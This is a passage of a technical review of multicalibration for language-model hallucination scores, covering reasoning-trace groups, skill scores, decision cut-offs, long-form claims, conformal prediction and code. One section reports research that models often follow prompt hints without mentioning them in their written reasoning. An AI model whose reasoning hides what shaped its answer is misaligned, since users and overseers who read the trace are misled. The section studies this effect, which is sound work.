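| Mean gASCE, reasoning only | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.032 |
| Mean gASCE, joint | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Worst topic, topics only | 0.031 | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.090 |
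| Worst topic, reasoning only | 0.029 | 0.092 | 0.057 | 0.192 |
| Worst topic, joint | 0.030 | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.096 |

On the first three benchmarks, the reasoning groups account for most of the reduction in Brier score. Histogram binning has a Brier score of 0.137 on MMLU. Clusters lower it by 0.010, reasoning groups by 0.024, and both together by 0.025. A larger number of groups can't explain this, since there are only ten reasoning groups and between 27 and 42 clusters.

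PopQA is the exception. Clusters alone do better there than reasoning groups alone, and adding the reasoning groups lowers the Brier score by only 0.005. Each score has a standard error of 0.004. The standard error of the difference is probably smaller, because both corrections used the same test questions, but Fedorova and colleagues do not report it.

Adding the reasoning groups has little effect on calibration within topics. The mean error changes by at most 0.003, and the worst-topic error falls on two benchmarks and rises on the other two, each time by about one standard error or less. This roughly matches the method's guarantee, because the basic algorithm stops only when every group, including every topic, is within the tolerance.

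Joint groups also improve on clusters alone when IGLB is used instead of IGHB. The Brier score fell from 0.127 to 0.112 on MMLU, from 0.161 to 0.141 on MMLU-Pro, from 0.181 to 0.158 on TriviaQA and from 0.109 to 0.103 on PopQA.

The ten questions helped much less with a different task, predicting whether people would judge a response unsafe. On BeaverTails, a dataset with human safety labels, the questions lowered the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106. Five further questions about safety reasoning lowered it to 0.102 but raised the worst-topic error from 0.062 to 0.106.

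### Smaller labelling models and simple word counts

Fedorova and colleagues repeated the labelling with Qwen3-8B, which had written the traces, and with the smaller Qwen3-4B. They also tried four text features that need no labelling model: the length of the trace, and how often it contains hedges such as "perhaps", contrasts such as "however" and tentative phrases such as "I think". For each feature, they used a separate sample to choose the cut-off that best separated correct from incorrect answers, and formed one group on each side of it. The table gives the Brier scores when clusters are also included.

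| Source of the reasoning groups | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, clusters only | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.124 | 0.155 | 0.178 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.170 | 0.108 |
| Text features | 0.118 | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.113 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Every version improves on clusters alone. On the first three benchmarks, the text features achieve about 60% of the gain from Gemma4-31B's labels and do about as well as Qwen3-8B's labels or slightly better. They take almost no compute, so an operator could try them before paying for a large labelling model. On PopQA, the text features hardly help, while labels from all three models lower the score by 0.005 or 0.006.

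Other studies find that simple counts from the reasoning trace help predict errors. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, argue that length alone is a useful signal. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, predicted correctness on clinical questions from three counts: the length of the trace, the number of self-directed questions in it and the number of times "Wait" appears. A regression on these counts had a Brier score of 0.095 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.116 for s1.1-32B on held-out questions. Predicting each model's overall accuracy for every question would score about 0.13.

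The signal is weaker in some settings. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) covers 347,496 traces from six models, on medical, financial, legal and other questions. It reports that with the best of more than ten methods, a correct answer had only a 67% chance of scoring higher than a wrong one.

Hedging in the answer itself is even less informative. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and the corresponding chance was 56% for a three-level rating of how firmly the answer was worded. A model may write down doubts while reasoning that don't appear in its answer, so the trace is worth reading if it is available.

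### Is the doubt about the answer or the question?

Correcting for reasoning groups alone also improves calibration within topics. Compared with histogram binning, it lowers the mean and worst-topic errors on all four benchmarks. Fedorova and colleagues take this to suggest that the errors in the score depend on "how the model reasoned, rather than what it was asked about".

PopQA doesn't fit this conclusion well. Clusters cut the mean topic error there from 0.041 to 0.009, but reasoning groups cut it only to 0.032, so the question's subject clearly matters on that benchmark.

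Where reasoning groups do well, it may be partly because they identify hard questions. In the study by Nyandwi and colleagues, language models' traces that expressed uncertainty led to correct answers 13.9 percentage points less often than other traces. The study also compared traces for the same problem, using eight traces written by Qwen3-4B for each of 250 maths problems. Uncertain traces were correct 9.4 points less often than the others in the version not trained to reason at length, but about as often (0.6 points more) in the version with that training. In the trained version, expressed uncertainty therefore mostly showed that a problem was hard and hardly helped to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

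By contrast, for the version trained to reason at length, traces that contained a self-correction were correct 26.7 percentage points more often than other traces for the same problem. So some properties of a trace may depend on the particular attempt and others on the question. The test covered one small model and one kind of task, and GPT-4o had access to the correct answers when it labelled the traces.

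Information about difficulty is still useful to a hallucination score if the raw score misses it. But an operator might get some of that benefit without the trace, for example from the difficulty ratings of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues. Fedorova and colleagues compared reasoning groups only with clusters, which sort questions by subject rather than difficulty.

### Reasoning that does not show how the answer arose

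A model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research in which models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning, and other work which found that models can keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. How often models mention a hint depends on its form. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), they acknowledged correct hints written as equations more than 80% of the time on two maths benchmarks, but plain hints often less than 10% of the time, even though the plain hints improved their accuracy.

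This objection would be serious if the groups were meant to explain the answers. Fedorova and colleagues reply that the labels describe only the text, and that the method works as long as the labelled properties remain statistically related to errors in the score. For example, if a model used unusually confident wording when it was uncertain, a question about such wording could still define a useful group. They add that the scores are not used to train the model, so the method does not reward it for manipulating its reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) supports the first point, noting that a trace can correlate with the answer even when the model took a shortcut that bypassed the written reasoning.

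The reply is convincing for calibration, which concerns only how often answers are correct. Half of the 34 computer-security answers were wrong, whether or not weighing several options influenced the model's choice. But the correction relies on a pattern in past data, and that pattern may change. If users start to include their own guesses in their questions, the model may adopt a wrong guess without saying so and write a confident trace. The answer will then get a high score unless the calibration set contains such questions. A new version of the model may also express doubt differently, so the operator would have to label new traces and fit the correction again.

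For the same reason, an operator should be careful when explaining a low score to users. The data can support the claim that answers with reasoning like this are often wrong, but not the claim that a particular answer is doubtful because the model hesitated.

### One model, one raw score and access to the trace

The evidence for using reasoning groups in multicalibration comes from one preprint and, for hallucinations, from one answering model, Qwen3-8B. Models differ widely in how they reason. Nyandwi and colleagues found expressed uncertainty in 25% to 85% of answers from models trained to reason at length, depending on the benchmark, and in 4% to 28% of answers from comparable models without this training. The same ten questions could therefore divide another model's answers quite differently, and Qwen3-8B's results don't show how much the groups would help for that model.

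The study also used only one raw score, and the True/False prompt did not include the trace, so some of the gain may come from using the trace at all. Fedorova and colleagues prefer groups to the obvious alternative, a raw score from a model that reads the reasoning, because such a score would still need correcting for topics, while groups can be added to any existing score. But they did not test the alternative, which might work well. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tested six models on six datasets and found that models that reason at length state their confidence more accurately.

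An operator who can run Gemma4-31B on every trace could also ask it directly whether the answer is correct. Correcting the resulting score with clusters alone would be a demanding baseline for the reasoning groups, because it would use the same large model and the same text.

Finally, forming these groups requires the reasoning trace, and companies that sell access to their models often return only a compressed summary of it. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, counted hedging words in full traces from four models and in summaries from three commercial ones. Across all seven models, answers were correct 96.1% of the time when the reasoning contained no hedging. But hedging was absent from 53.3% of the summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from only 0.9% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. That 0.9% was seven summaries, four of which accompanied correct answers. A customer may therefore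 get a useful signal from one provider's summaries and almost none from another's, while the provider can form the groups from the full trace.

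## How well do the corrected scores tell right answers from wrong ones?

Most of the results so far are Brier scores, which combine calibration with discrimination, the ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Flagging doubtful answers requires discrimination, but a calibrated score can have none. For example, giving every answer the base rate as its score is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between answers.

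### AUROC and the Brier skill score

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC is 0.5 for a constant score and 1 for a perfect ranking.

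AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so linear scaling with a positive slope cannot change it. Halving every score, for example, would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. A correction by group can change the AUROC because it can move scores in one group past those in another. In the example of state capitals and citations, every answer first scores 0.8 and the AUROC is 0.5. When the capitals score 0.95 and the citations 0.65, the AUROC rises to 0.73. But the scores within each half are still equal, so they don't help someone who asks only for citations tell real ones from invented ones.

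Neither Detommaso and colleagues nor Fedorova and colleagues report AUROC. The chances given earlier for the studies of Jais, of large reasoning models and of the wording of answers, between 56% and 67%, are AUROCs, but none of them is for a multicalibrated score.

For the two main studies, the best substitute is the Brier skill score, which compares a score with the constant. With b for the base rate,

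skill = 1 − Brier score / ( b(1 − b) )

The denominator is the Brier score of a constant equal to b. A skill of 0 means the score does no better than this constant, 1 means it is perfect, and a negative value means it does worse.

Skill still depends partly on calibration. The Brier score is the ASCE plus the average of a(p)(1 − a(p)), where a(p) is the share of correct answers at score p. The variance of all outcomes, b(1 − b), is that same average plus the variance of a(p) across answers. Subtracting one from the other gives

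skill = ( variance of a(p) − ASCE ) / ( b(1 − b) )

Skill is therefore high when accuracy differs a lot between score levels and calibration error is small. If the score is perfectly calibrated, skill also equals the average score of correct answers minus the average score of wrong ones. In the corrected example, skill is 1 − 0.1375/0.16 = 0.14. Correct answers score 0.83 on average and wrong ones 0.69, a difference of 0.14.

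### MathQA: calibrated scores that hardly vary

Detommaso and colleagues report classification accuracy alongside the Brier score. They predict an answer is correct if its score is above ½, and measure how often this prediction is right. Accuracy also mixes calibration with discrimination. On MMLU, linear scaling (LS) raised it from 49.6% to 63.0% just by moving scores across the ½ mark. The two best methods with groups, GCULR and IGLB, reached 63.8% and 63.4%.

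The published figures make it possible to check whether the corrections do more on MathQA than predict the base rate. Histogram binning, LS, GCULR and IGLB all have a classification accuracy of 77.79% and a Brier score of 0.1727 or 0.1728. If 77.79% of the answers have the same outcome, a constant equal to the base rate classifies 77.79% of them correctly and has a Brier score of

0.7779 × 0.2221 = 0.1728

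The variation across the four language models is also consistent with constant scores. Accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.0085 across the models. If the scores were constant, the Brier score would have a standard deviation of about (2 × 0.7779 − 1) × 0.0085 = 0.0047, which is the published value.

The constant was probably near 0.22 rather than 0.78. MathQA questions have five options, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. Before correction, only 31.3% of the predictions were right, as one would expect if most raw scores were above ½ and most answers were wrong. The corrected scores may still have varied a little, but if they are calibrated, a Brier score within 0.0001 of the constant's means they typically differ from the base rate by at most about one percentage point. An operator would learn that these models are usually wrong on MathQA, but not which answers to trust.

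Detommaso and colleagues do not publish base rates, so one cannot calculate the exact skill on their other benchmarks. But b(1 − b) is never more than 0.25, so skill is at most 1 − 4 × the Brier score. For IGLB with the True/False score, the average skill is therefore at most about 3% on BigBench, 6% on OpenBookQA, 10% on MMLU, 19% on TruthfulQA and 21% on TriviaQA. The true values could be much lower.

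The missing base rates also make it hard to compare raw scores, because the 2024 study uses each raw score both to select an answer and to estimate whether that answer is correct. On MMLU after LS, the multiple-choice score had a lower Brier score than the True/False score (0.2076 against 0.2281). If the True/False score selected correct answers 50% of the time and the multiple-choice score 64% of the time, constant scores equal to those rates would have Brier scores that differ by about as much. The lower Brier score may therefore reflect better answers rather than better detection of wrong ones. A fair comparison would apply every raw score to the same answer for each question.

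### Skill in the 2026 study

Fedorova and colleagues judge the same answers throughout and publish the base rates, so their results can be converted to skill. The table is calculated from their published accuracies and Brier scores. "Text features" are the groups based on trace length and word counts.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw True/False score | −67% | −93% | −25% | −130% |
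| Histogram binning, no groups | 2% | 1% | 11% | 11% |
| Topic clusters | 9% | 12% | 21% | 31% |
| Reasoning groups | 19% | 24% | 30% | 25% |
| Topic clusters and text features | 15% | 20% | 27% | 32% |
| Topic clusters and reasoning groups | 19% | 25% | 31% | 35% |

The standard errors of the Brier scores correspond to about two or three points of skill, so the binned scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro are indistinguishable from a constant. Groups add information that these scores lack. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, correct answers on MMLU would have an average score of 83.6% after binning, and wrong ones 81.7%. With topic clusters and reasoning groups together, the averages would be 86.5% and 67.2%. Adding the reasoning groups to the clusters lowers the Brier score on MMLU by 11%, which raises the skill from 9% to 19%. On PopQA, where the clusters alone already reach a skill of 31%,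 adding the reasoning groups raises it only to 35%.

Even a skill of 35% leaves most of the variation in outcomes unexplained, and how useful it is depends on where it comes from. Topic clusters gain skill partly by separating topics Qwen3-8B usually gets right from topics it usually gets wrong. That helps a general chatbot, but would help little for a chatbot that covers only one of these topics. Reasoning groups can also separate answers within a topic, as in the computer-security example. Fedorova and colleagues do not report how much of the overall gain comes from within topics.

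### When is grouping worth its cost?

Grouping requires labelled answers, computation and tuning, and an ordinary correction may do nearly as well. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) examined this trade-off in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, though not for hallucination scores. They trained classifiers on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, and defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups for each dataset. They compared leaving the classifier as it was, applying an ordinary correction such as isotonic regression, and applying a multicalibration algorithm. They ran multicalibration more than 45,000 times, using the 2018 algorithm, of which IGHB is a variant, and a family of algorithms from 2023 based on two-player games.

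Multicalibration needs labelled examples that the classifier has not been trained on, which leaves fewer examples for training. To make the comparison fair, Hansen and colleagues trained the uncorrected classifiers on all the data outside the validation and test sets. For the corrected classifiers, they varied the share of data reserved for correction. Their main measure was the worst group's calibration error, calculated with a smoothed version of the ECE that needs no bins.

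On tabular data, classifiers that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated within groups too. For small neural networks trained on a survey of medical spending, the worst-group error was 0.086 without correction, 0.104 with the 2018 algorithm and 0.076 with the 2023 algorithms, but these differences were not statistically significant. Badly calibrated classifiers improved more. The error of naive Bayes, a simple method known for producing extreme probabilities, fell from 0.287 to 0.104 with the 2018 algorithm, but isotonic regression, which uses no groups, lowered it to 0.122. Grouping helped the neural networks on a mortgage dataset, but reaching the lowest group error required reserving 40% of the training data and lowered accuracy by about two points.

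The language experiments used two classifiers rather than chatbots. Hansen and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT to detect toxic comments in the Civil Comments dataset, where the groups included comments mentioning words such as "Muslim" or "Black". They also trained ResNet-56, a neural network, from scratch to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, with groups for reviews containing words such as "book" or "food".

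| | DistilBERT: worst-group error | DistilBERT: accuracy | ResNet-56: worst-group error | ResNet-56: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.060 | 91.5% | 0.094 | 86.7% |
| Isotonic regression, no groups | 0.032 | 91.6% | 0.078 | 86.3% |
| 2018 multicalibration algorithm | 0.043 | 91.5% | 0.047 | 84.8% |
| 2023 multicalibration algorithms | 0.043 | 91.5% | 0.081 | 86.3% |

Hansen and colleagues report that the 2018 algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of their six language and image experiments, in some cases by half or more. But for DistilBERT, isotonic regression reduced it more. For ResNet-56, the 2018 algorithm clearly did best on group error, but accuracy fell by almost two points. These results are averages over only three random splits.

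Ordinary corrections are sometimes nearly as good as multicalibration, have no settings to tune and take very little computation. Multicalibration algorithms are very sensitive to their settings. On tabular data, a full search took one to two hours for a single classifier with 100,000 calibration examples, and it took much longer for text and images. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the 2023 algorithms on tabular data if there is time for only a small search, although the 2018 algorithm did better on text and images. They also recommend the smoothed error measure, because on small datasets the choice of measure can change which method appears best.

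These findings apply only partly to hallucination scores. Raw True/False scores are badly calibrated, which makes them more like naive Bayes than the neural networks, so some correction is clearly worthwhile. Correction also usually takes no data away from training, because an operator who collects 5,000 labelled answers is unlikely to retrain the language model on them. Hansen and colleagues chose groups that need protection from unfair treatment, whereas the reasoning groups in the 2026 study were chosen because they might reveal errors. Grouping could therefore be expected to improve the scores' discrimination more in the 2026 study than in theirs.

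An operator could also use the labelled answers to train a classifier that predicts directly from the embedding, the raw score and the trace whether an answer is correct. Such a classifier would be the natural alternative to multicalibration if the aim is only to find wrong answers, but neither of the two main papers compares them. Multicalibration has a clearer advantage if the operator also needs reliable probabilities for particular topics.

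### Replies to Hansen and colleagues

Later work has not settled the question. *MCGRAD* reported much larger reductions in multicalibration error than the 2018 algorithm achieved, but on tabular data. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) supports the case for ordinary methods in a test on US census data. Isotonic regression lowered the paper's measure of multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, the best result of the five methods compared. Platt scaling, another ordinary method, raised it to 0.41, so simple corrections are not always safe.

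In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) ask whether multicalibration is worth the data it uses. They attribute part of the problem to repeated rounding, because every score level needs enough examples and a badly chosen grid may do more damage as the rounds go on. Their alternative follows MCGrad and rounds only once, at the end. They prove that this yields a multicalibrated score if the models trained in each round are flexible enough.

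This approach still has a data requirement. More flexible models need more examples, and Globus-Harris and Livni Navon state that their method does not necessarily beat the standard bound, under which the number of examples grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ for a calibration error of ε. Halving the error would then take about 16 times as many examples, compared with about eight times as many at the best possible rate of about 1/ε³. Their contribution is mainly theoretical, so it is not yet known whether the approach would reverse the results of Hansen and colleagues.

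### From a score to a decision

A score is useful if it leads to better decisions about what to show users. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that a provider could add a warning to an answer that is probably a hallucination, or withhold a response that is probably unsafe. The right cut-offs for these decisions depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

In an invented example, withholding a correct answer has a loss of 1 and showing a wrong answer has a loss of 2. A warning always adds a loss of 0.2 because it slows the reader down, but it halves the loss from a wrong answer. If r = 1 − f(x) is the hallucination risk, the expected losses are as follows.

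| Action | Cost if correct | Cost if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show | 0 | 2 | 2r |
| Show with a warning | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 + r |
| Withhold | 1 | 0 | 1 − r |

Showing the answer has the lowest expected loss when the risk r is below 20%, because 2r is then less than 0.2 + r. Withholding it has the lowest expected loss when r is above 40%, because 1 − r is then less than 0.2 + r. Between 20% and 40%, showing the answer with a warning has the lowest expected loss.

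A constant score would lead to the same action for every answer. Qwen3-8B's base rate of wrong answers is 17% on MMLU and 79% on PopQA, so with these rates as scores, the operator would show every MMLU answer without a warning and withhold every PopQA answer.

The computer-security answers show how adding a group can help. All 87 had topic-corrected scores between 70% and 80%, so their stated risk was between 20% and 30% and the operator would add a warning to each. The warnings would carry a penalty of 87 × 0.2 = 17.4, and the 22 wrong answers would add another 22, for a total of 39.4. Suppose the operator also knows in which traces the model considered several plausible answers. Those 34 answers have a risk of 50%, so the operator withholds them, and the 17 correct ones among them add a penalty of 17. The other 53 have a risk of about 9%, so the operator shows them without a warning, and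 the 5 wrong ones add 10. The total penalty falls to 27, a reduction of almost a third. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it uses accuracies measured on the same answers.

The example also shows why calibration within groups matters for such a rule. If a score is exactly multicalibrated, answers with a stated risk of 25% are wrong 25% of the time in every group, so the same cut-offs are best in every group. If it is calibrated only overall, one set of cut-offs can be too strict for some groups and too lenient for others. Hansen and colleagues cite a system for identifying high-risk patients that had different calibration errors for different racial groups. When a hospital applies one cut-off to such scores, patients in some groups may get less access to care than their risk justifies.

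Approximate multicalibration gives weaker protection. After the joint correction, the typical gap in the worst topic was still 17 percentage points on MMLU and 31 on PopQA. Even allowing for sampling noise, gaps this large could move many answers across a cut-off.

A gap between stated and true risk does harm only if it changes what the operator does with an answer. If answers have a stated risk of 80% and a true risk of 60%, the operator withholds them either way. If the stated risk is 15% and the true risk is 35%, the gap is also 20 points, but the operator shows the answers without a warning, and the expected loss is 0.70 per answer instead of 0.55. Because gASCE counts both gaps equally, an operator should also measure the accuracy in each important group for answers with scores near the cut-offs.

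## Does the method work for free-form answers and long texts?

In most of the experiments described so far, the model picked an option or gave a short answer, so a program could check each answer against a key. Chatbots more often write sentences or whole pages. The correction algorithms can handle such text because they need only a raw score, a label and group memberships for each answer, but the scores and labels are harder to get.

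When a question has no answer options, someone has to decide which wordings count as correct. For TriviaQA, Detommaso and colleagues judged answers by their word overlap with the reference answer. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer anywhere. This rule accepts "either Paris or Lyon" when the reference answer is "Paris".

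Token probabilities may also be missing, because many companies return only the model's text. A second, open model can then read the question and the answer and supply the probabilities for a True/False score. Another option is to ask the original model for "True" or "False" several times and use the share of "True" replies, but this costs more. Long texts are harder to score because a single label gives little information about, for example, a biography with twenty true statements and four false ones.

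### Ten raw scores and a limited budget

*Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* compares ten raw scores. Three rely on resampling, which means asking the same question again and comparing the new answers with the original.

| Raw score | How it works | Language model calls per answer |
|---|---|---|
| True/False | Asks whether the answer is correct | 1 |
| Three variants of True/False | Ask whether the answer contradicts the input, itself or known facts | 1 each |
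| Stated probability | Asks for a number between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Inverse perplexity | Measures how probable the wording is | 1 |
| Contradiction classifier | A small classifier compares the answer with the question | 0 |
| SelfCheckGPT | The classifier compares the answer with ten new ones | 10 |
| Similarity degree | Adds up the answer's agreement with each new one | 10 |
| Hallucination Rail | Shows a language model all the new answers and asks whether the original agrees | At least 10 |

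The researchers first multicalibrated each score separately, with iterative patches on clusters of question-and-answer embeddings. They then combined the N corrected scores f₁ to f_N in a logistic regression, fitted to the calibration labels:

logit f(x) = c₀ + c₁ · logit f₁(x) + … + c_N · logit f_N(x)

Of the four datasets, only TriviaQA contains answers that a model wrote for the study. Mistral-7B answered 17,944 TriviaQA questions. The other three datasets supply the text to judge. HaluEval has 10,000 summaries with their source documents, FEVER has 14,027 claims to check against documents, and the BIG-bench selection has 8,664 examples from 11 tasks. The researchers did not use resampling on these three.

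The table gives Brier scores on held-out data, with Mistral-7B as the judge. The study does not report base rates, but on every dataset at least one score put all answers on the same side of ½, so the base rate can be worked out from that score's accuracy. The first row is calculated from these base rates.

| | TriviaQA | HaluEval | BIG-bench | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at the base rate | 0.214 | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.250 |
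| True/False, raw | 0.247 | 0.385 | 0.363 | 0.074 |
| True/False, corrected | 0.182 | 0.198 | 0.207 | 0.073 |
| Best single score, corrected | 0.143 | 0.198 | 0.207 | 0.063 |
| All scores combined | 0.111 | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.054 |

Among the single scores, SelfCheckGPT did best on TriviaQA, the question about contradicting the input did best on FEVER, and the plain True/False score did best on the other two datasets. Combining the scores helped most on TriviaQA, where the skill rose from 33% for SelfCheckGPT alone to 48%.

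The full combination needs many language model calls, so the researchers also tested limits on the number of calls. For each limit, they fitted the regression to every subset of scores that stayed within it and kept the best one. Trying all subsets took 1.8 seconds. Two calls per answer were as good as the full combination on HaluEval and BIG-bench, and three were enough on FEVER. On TriviaQA, even five calls remained well behind the full combination. They gave the same accuracy as SelfCheckGPT with its ten new answers (80.1%), but a slightly higher Brier score (0.149).

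Resampling works only if a question has one correct answer. In the study's example, a model asked for a lunch recipe describes a soup in one reply and a salad in the next, so the two replies contradict each other although neither contains an error. Conversely, a model that makes the same mistake every time will look consistent.

### How much of this came from the groups?

The study also reports the uncorrected scores. On HaluEval, correcting the True/False score nearly halved its Brier score and raised its accuracy from 61.1% to 69.4%. SelfCheckGPT needed little correction on TriviaQA, where its Brier score fell from 0.150 to 0.143. On FEVER, the correction made the best score worse, raising its Brier score from 0.058 to 0.063 and lowering its accuracy from 94.0% to 93.1%.

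The study includes no ordinary calibration method, so these comparisons measure the effect of the whole correction. However, its results for weaker judges indirectly measure what the clusters contributed. If accuracy differed a lot between clusters and the correction used those differences, even a useless raw score would have a Brier score well below the constant's after correction. OpenLLaMA-13B's True/False score was nearly useless. After multicalibration, its Brier scores were 0.213 on TriviaQA, 0.250 on HaluEval, 0.250 on BIG-bench and 0.251 on FEVER. It beat the constant only on TriviaQA, by about 0.001.

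The clusters alone added almost nothing in this study, and ordinary calibration could probably have achieved most of the improvement in the better scores. One reason may be that a loose tolerance stopped the algorithm before it used the clusters. Fedorova and colleagues did get a clear gain from clusters on TriviaQA.

The regression that combines the scores has no group terms, so its output may not be multicalibrated even if every input score is. An operator who needs calibration within each group should therefore combine the scores first and then multicalibrate the result.

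### One score for each claim in a long text

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, score each claim separately because a long text can mix true and false claims. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct for biographies of 8,541 people who appear in Google search questions. Llama 2 then broke each biography into small, independent statements, such as "Henry Cavill is British". This gave 206,620 claims from Llama 2's biographies, about 24 per person, and 297,714 from Mistral's.

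An automated pipeline labelled the claims. For each claim, it retrieved passages from Wikipedia, asked Llama 2 whether they supported the claim, and combined the answer with a likelihood estimate from another model. "Correct" therefore means that a small model, which makes errors, judged that Wikipedia supports the claim.

The groups come from Wikidata, a public database, so forming them doesn't require clustering or a labelling model. Liu and Wu used five attributes: the person's region of nationality, their sex or gender, whether they play professional sport, whether they have an entry in the film database IMDb, and how many properties Wikidata lists for them, which is a rough measure of how much information about them is available online. They formed 77 overlapping groups from single attributes and pairs, such as "few Wikidata properties and female". To use these groups, an operator must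 know whom a text is about and be able to look that person up.

The table shows the results for Llama 2's biographies with the True/False score, averaged over ten random splits. Each split put all claims about a person in either the calibration set or the test set.

| | Raw | HB | Platt scaling | IGHB | GCULR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses groups | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Brier score | 0.274 | 0.165 | 0.157 | 0.152 | 0.149 |
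| ASCE, all claims | 0.1177 | 0.0045 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Mean gASCE | 0.127 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Worst gASCE | 0.207 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

After Platt scaling, the score looks well calibrated overall, with a typical gap of 2 percentage points, but the gap in the worst group is still 25 points. GCULR, which in this study is Platt scaling with group terms added, reduces that gap to 8 points, so the improvement comes from the group terms. Across both models and three raw scores, the group terms lowered the Brier score by 4% to 8%.

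Histogram binning may not be a fair baseline here. Liu and Wu also tested a self-consistency score, the share of four further biographies that support the claim. This score takes only about five values, so with so many claims, binning should do at least about as well as Platt scaling. Yet its Brier score for Llama 2 was 0.169, worse than Platt scaling's 0.152. The comparison between Platt scaling and GCULR is safer.

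The groups that improved most all consisted of people with few Wikidata properties. With the self-consistency score, the typical gap for people from Europe or the Middle East with few properties fell from 24 points to 8. Chen and colleagues also found that overconfidence tends to be greater for people with few links on Wikipedia. Part of the effect may come from the labels, though, because a short Wikipedia article will fail to support some true claims about a person.

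### Conformal prediction: a guarantee for the whole text

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off on a score so that a chosen share of new cases, such as 90%, will meet a stated requirement. The guarantee holds on average over all cases and assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, but it holds even if the score is poor.

For a biography, the requirement is that every claim shown to the reader is correct. For each labelled biography, one finds the lowest cut-off that removes all its false claims. With n biographies and a permitted failure rate α, the method sorts these cut-offs and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose nine biographies need cut-offs of

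0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95

and α is 20%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is 0.70, and the operator deletes all claims that score lower. At least 80% of new biographies should then be free of false claims.

A calibrated score applies to each claim, while a conformal guarantee applies to the whole text. If a biography has 24 claims, each with a 90% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 24 are correct is only 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. To reach 90% for the whole text, a conformal method has to delete many claims. Sometimes it deletes all of them, which satisfies the guarantee because an empty text contains no false claims. The reader loses the deleted claims but gets a text that is probably free of errors. A calibrated score leaves every claim in place and lets each reader decide how much risk to accept.

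For a single answer, conformal prediction gives less information than a hallucination score. Detommaso and colleagues point out that when the label is yes or no, conformal prediction has only three useful outputs: "correct", "hallucination", or both, which means "don't know". A score can distinguish a 15% risk from a 45% risk.

Conformal guarantees, like calibration, can fail within groups. Liu and Wu tested two standard methods, the single cut-off described above and a regression that predicts a cut-off for each biography from its claims' scores. Both met their targets over all biographies, but within groups the share of error-free biographies missed the target by up to about 10 percentage points on average.

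They then tested a group version of each. One repeatedly resets the cut-off for the group with the largest miss, weighted by group size, much as IGHB patches scores. The other adds group terms to the regression, as GCULR does. Both reduced the average miss for both language models and all three raw scores. At a target of 90%, adding group terms reduced the miss from 6.6 points to 1.2 for Mistral's biographies of people with few Wikidata properties. Results for some groups got slightly worse, and the number of claims kept per biography hardly changed.

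The gains were smaller than for calibration, and they disappeared on a second dataset of 683 people. The conformal methods had only 546 biographies for fitting and 137 for testing, because each biography counts as one example however many claims it contains. The smallest groups had about seven test biographies. Claim-level GCULR still halved the mean gASCE on the same dataset, because it could use thousands of labelled claims. An operator with a few hundred labelled texts can therefore expect more from correcting individual claims than from a group-wise guarantee for whole texts.

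### Generated code

Programs are free-form text that a computer can check. *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) labelled a program as correct if it passed all the unit tests of its benchmark. These labels don't depend on wording, but a program with a bug can still pass if the tests are incomplete.

Three open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, each wrote ten solutions to every problem in three benchmarks, which gave 171,420 programs. LiveCodeBench has recent Python problems, while MultiPL-E and McEval cover 18 and 40 programming languages. All solutions to a problem, including those in other languages, went into the same part of the data.

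The raw score was inverse perplexity over the whole output, including the reasoning. For Qwen3-Coder, this worked better than using only the code or the last 40 tokens. The groups are based on the program's complexity (or the difficulty listed in the benchmark), its length and its language. Simple software can determine all of these without a language model.

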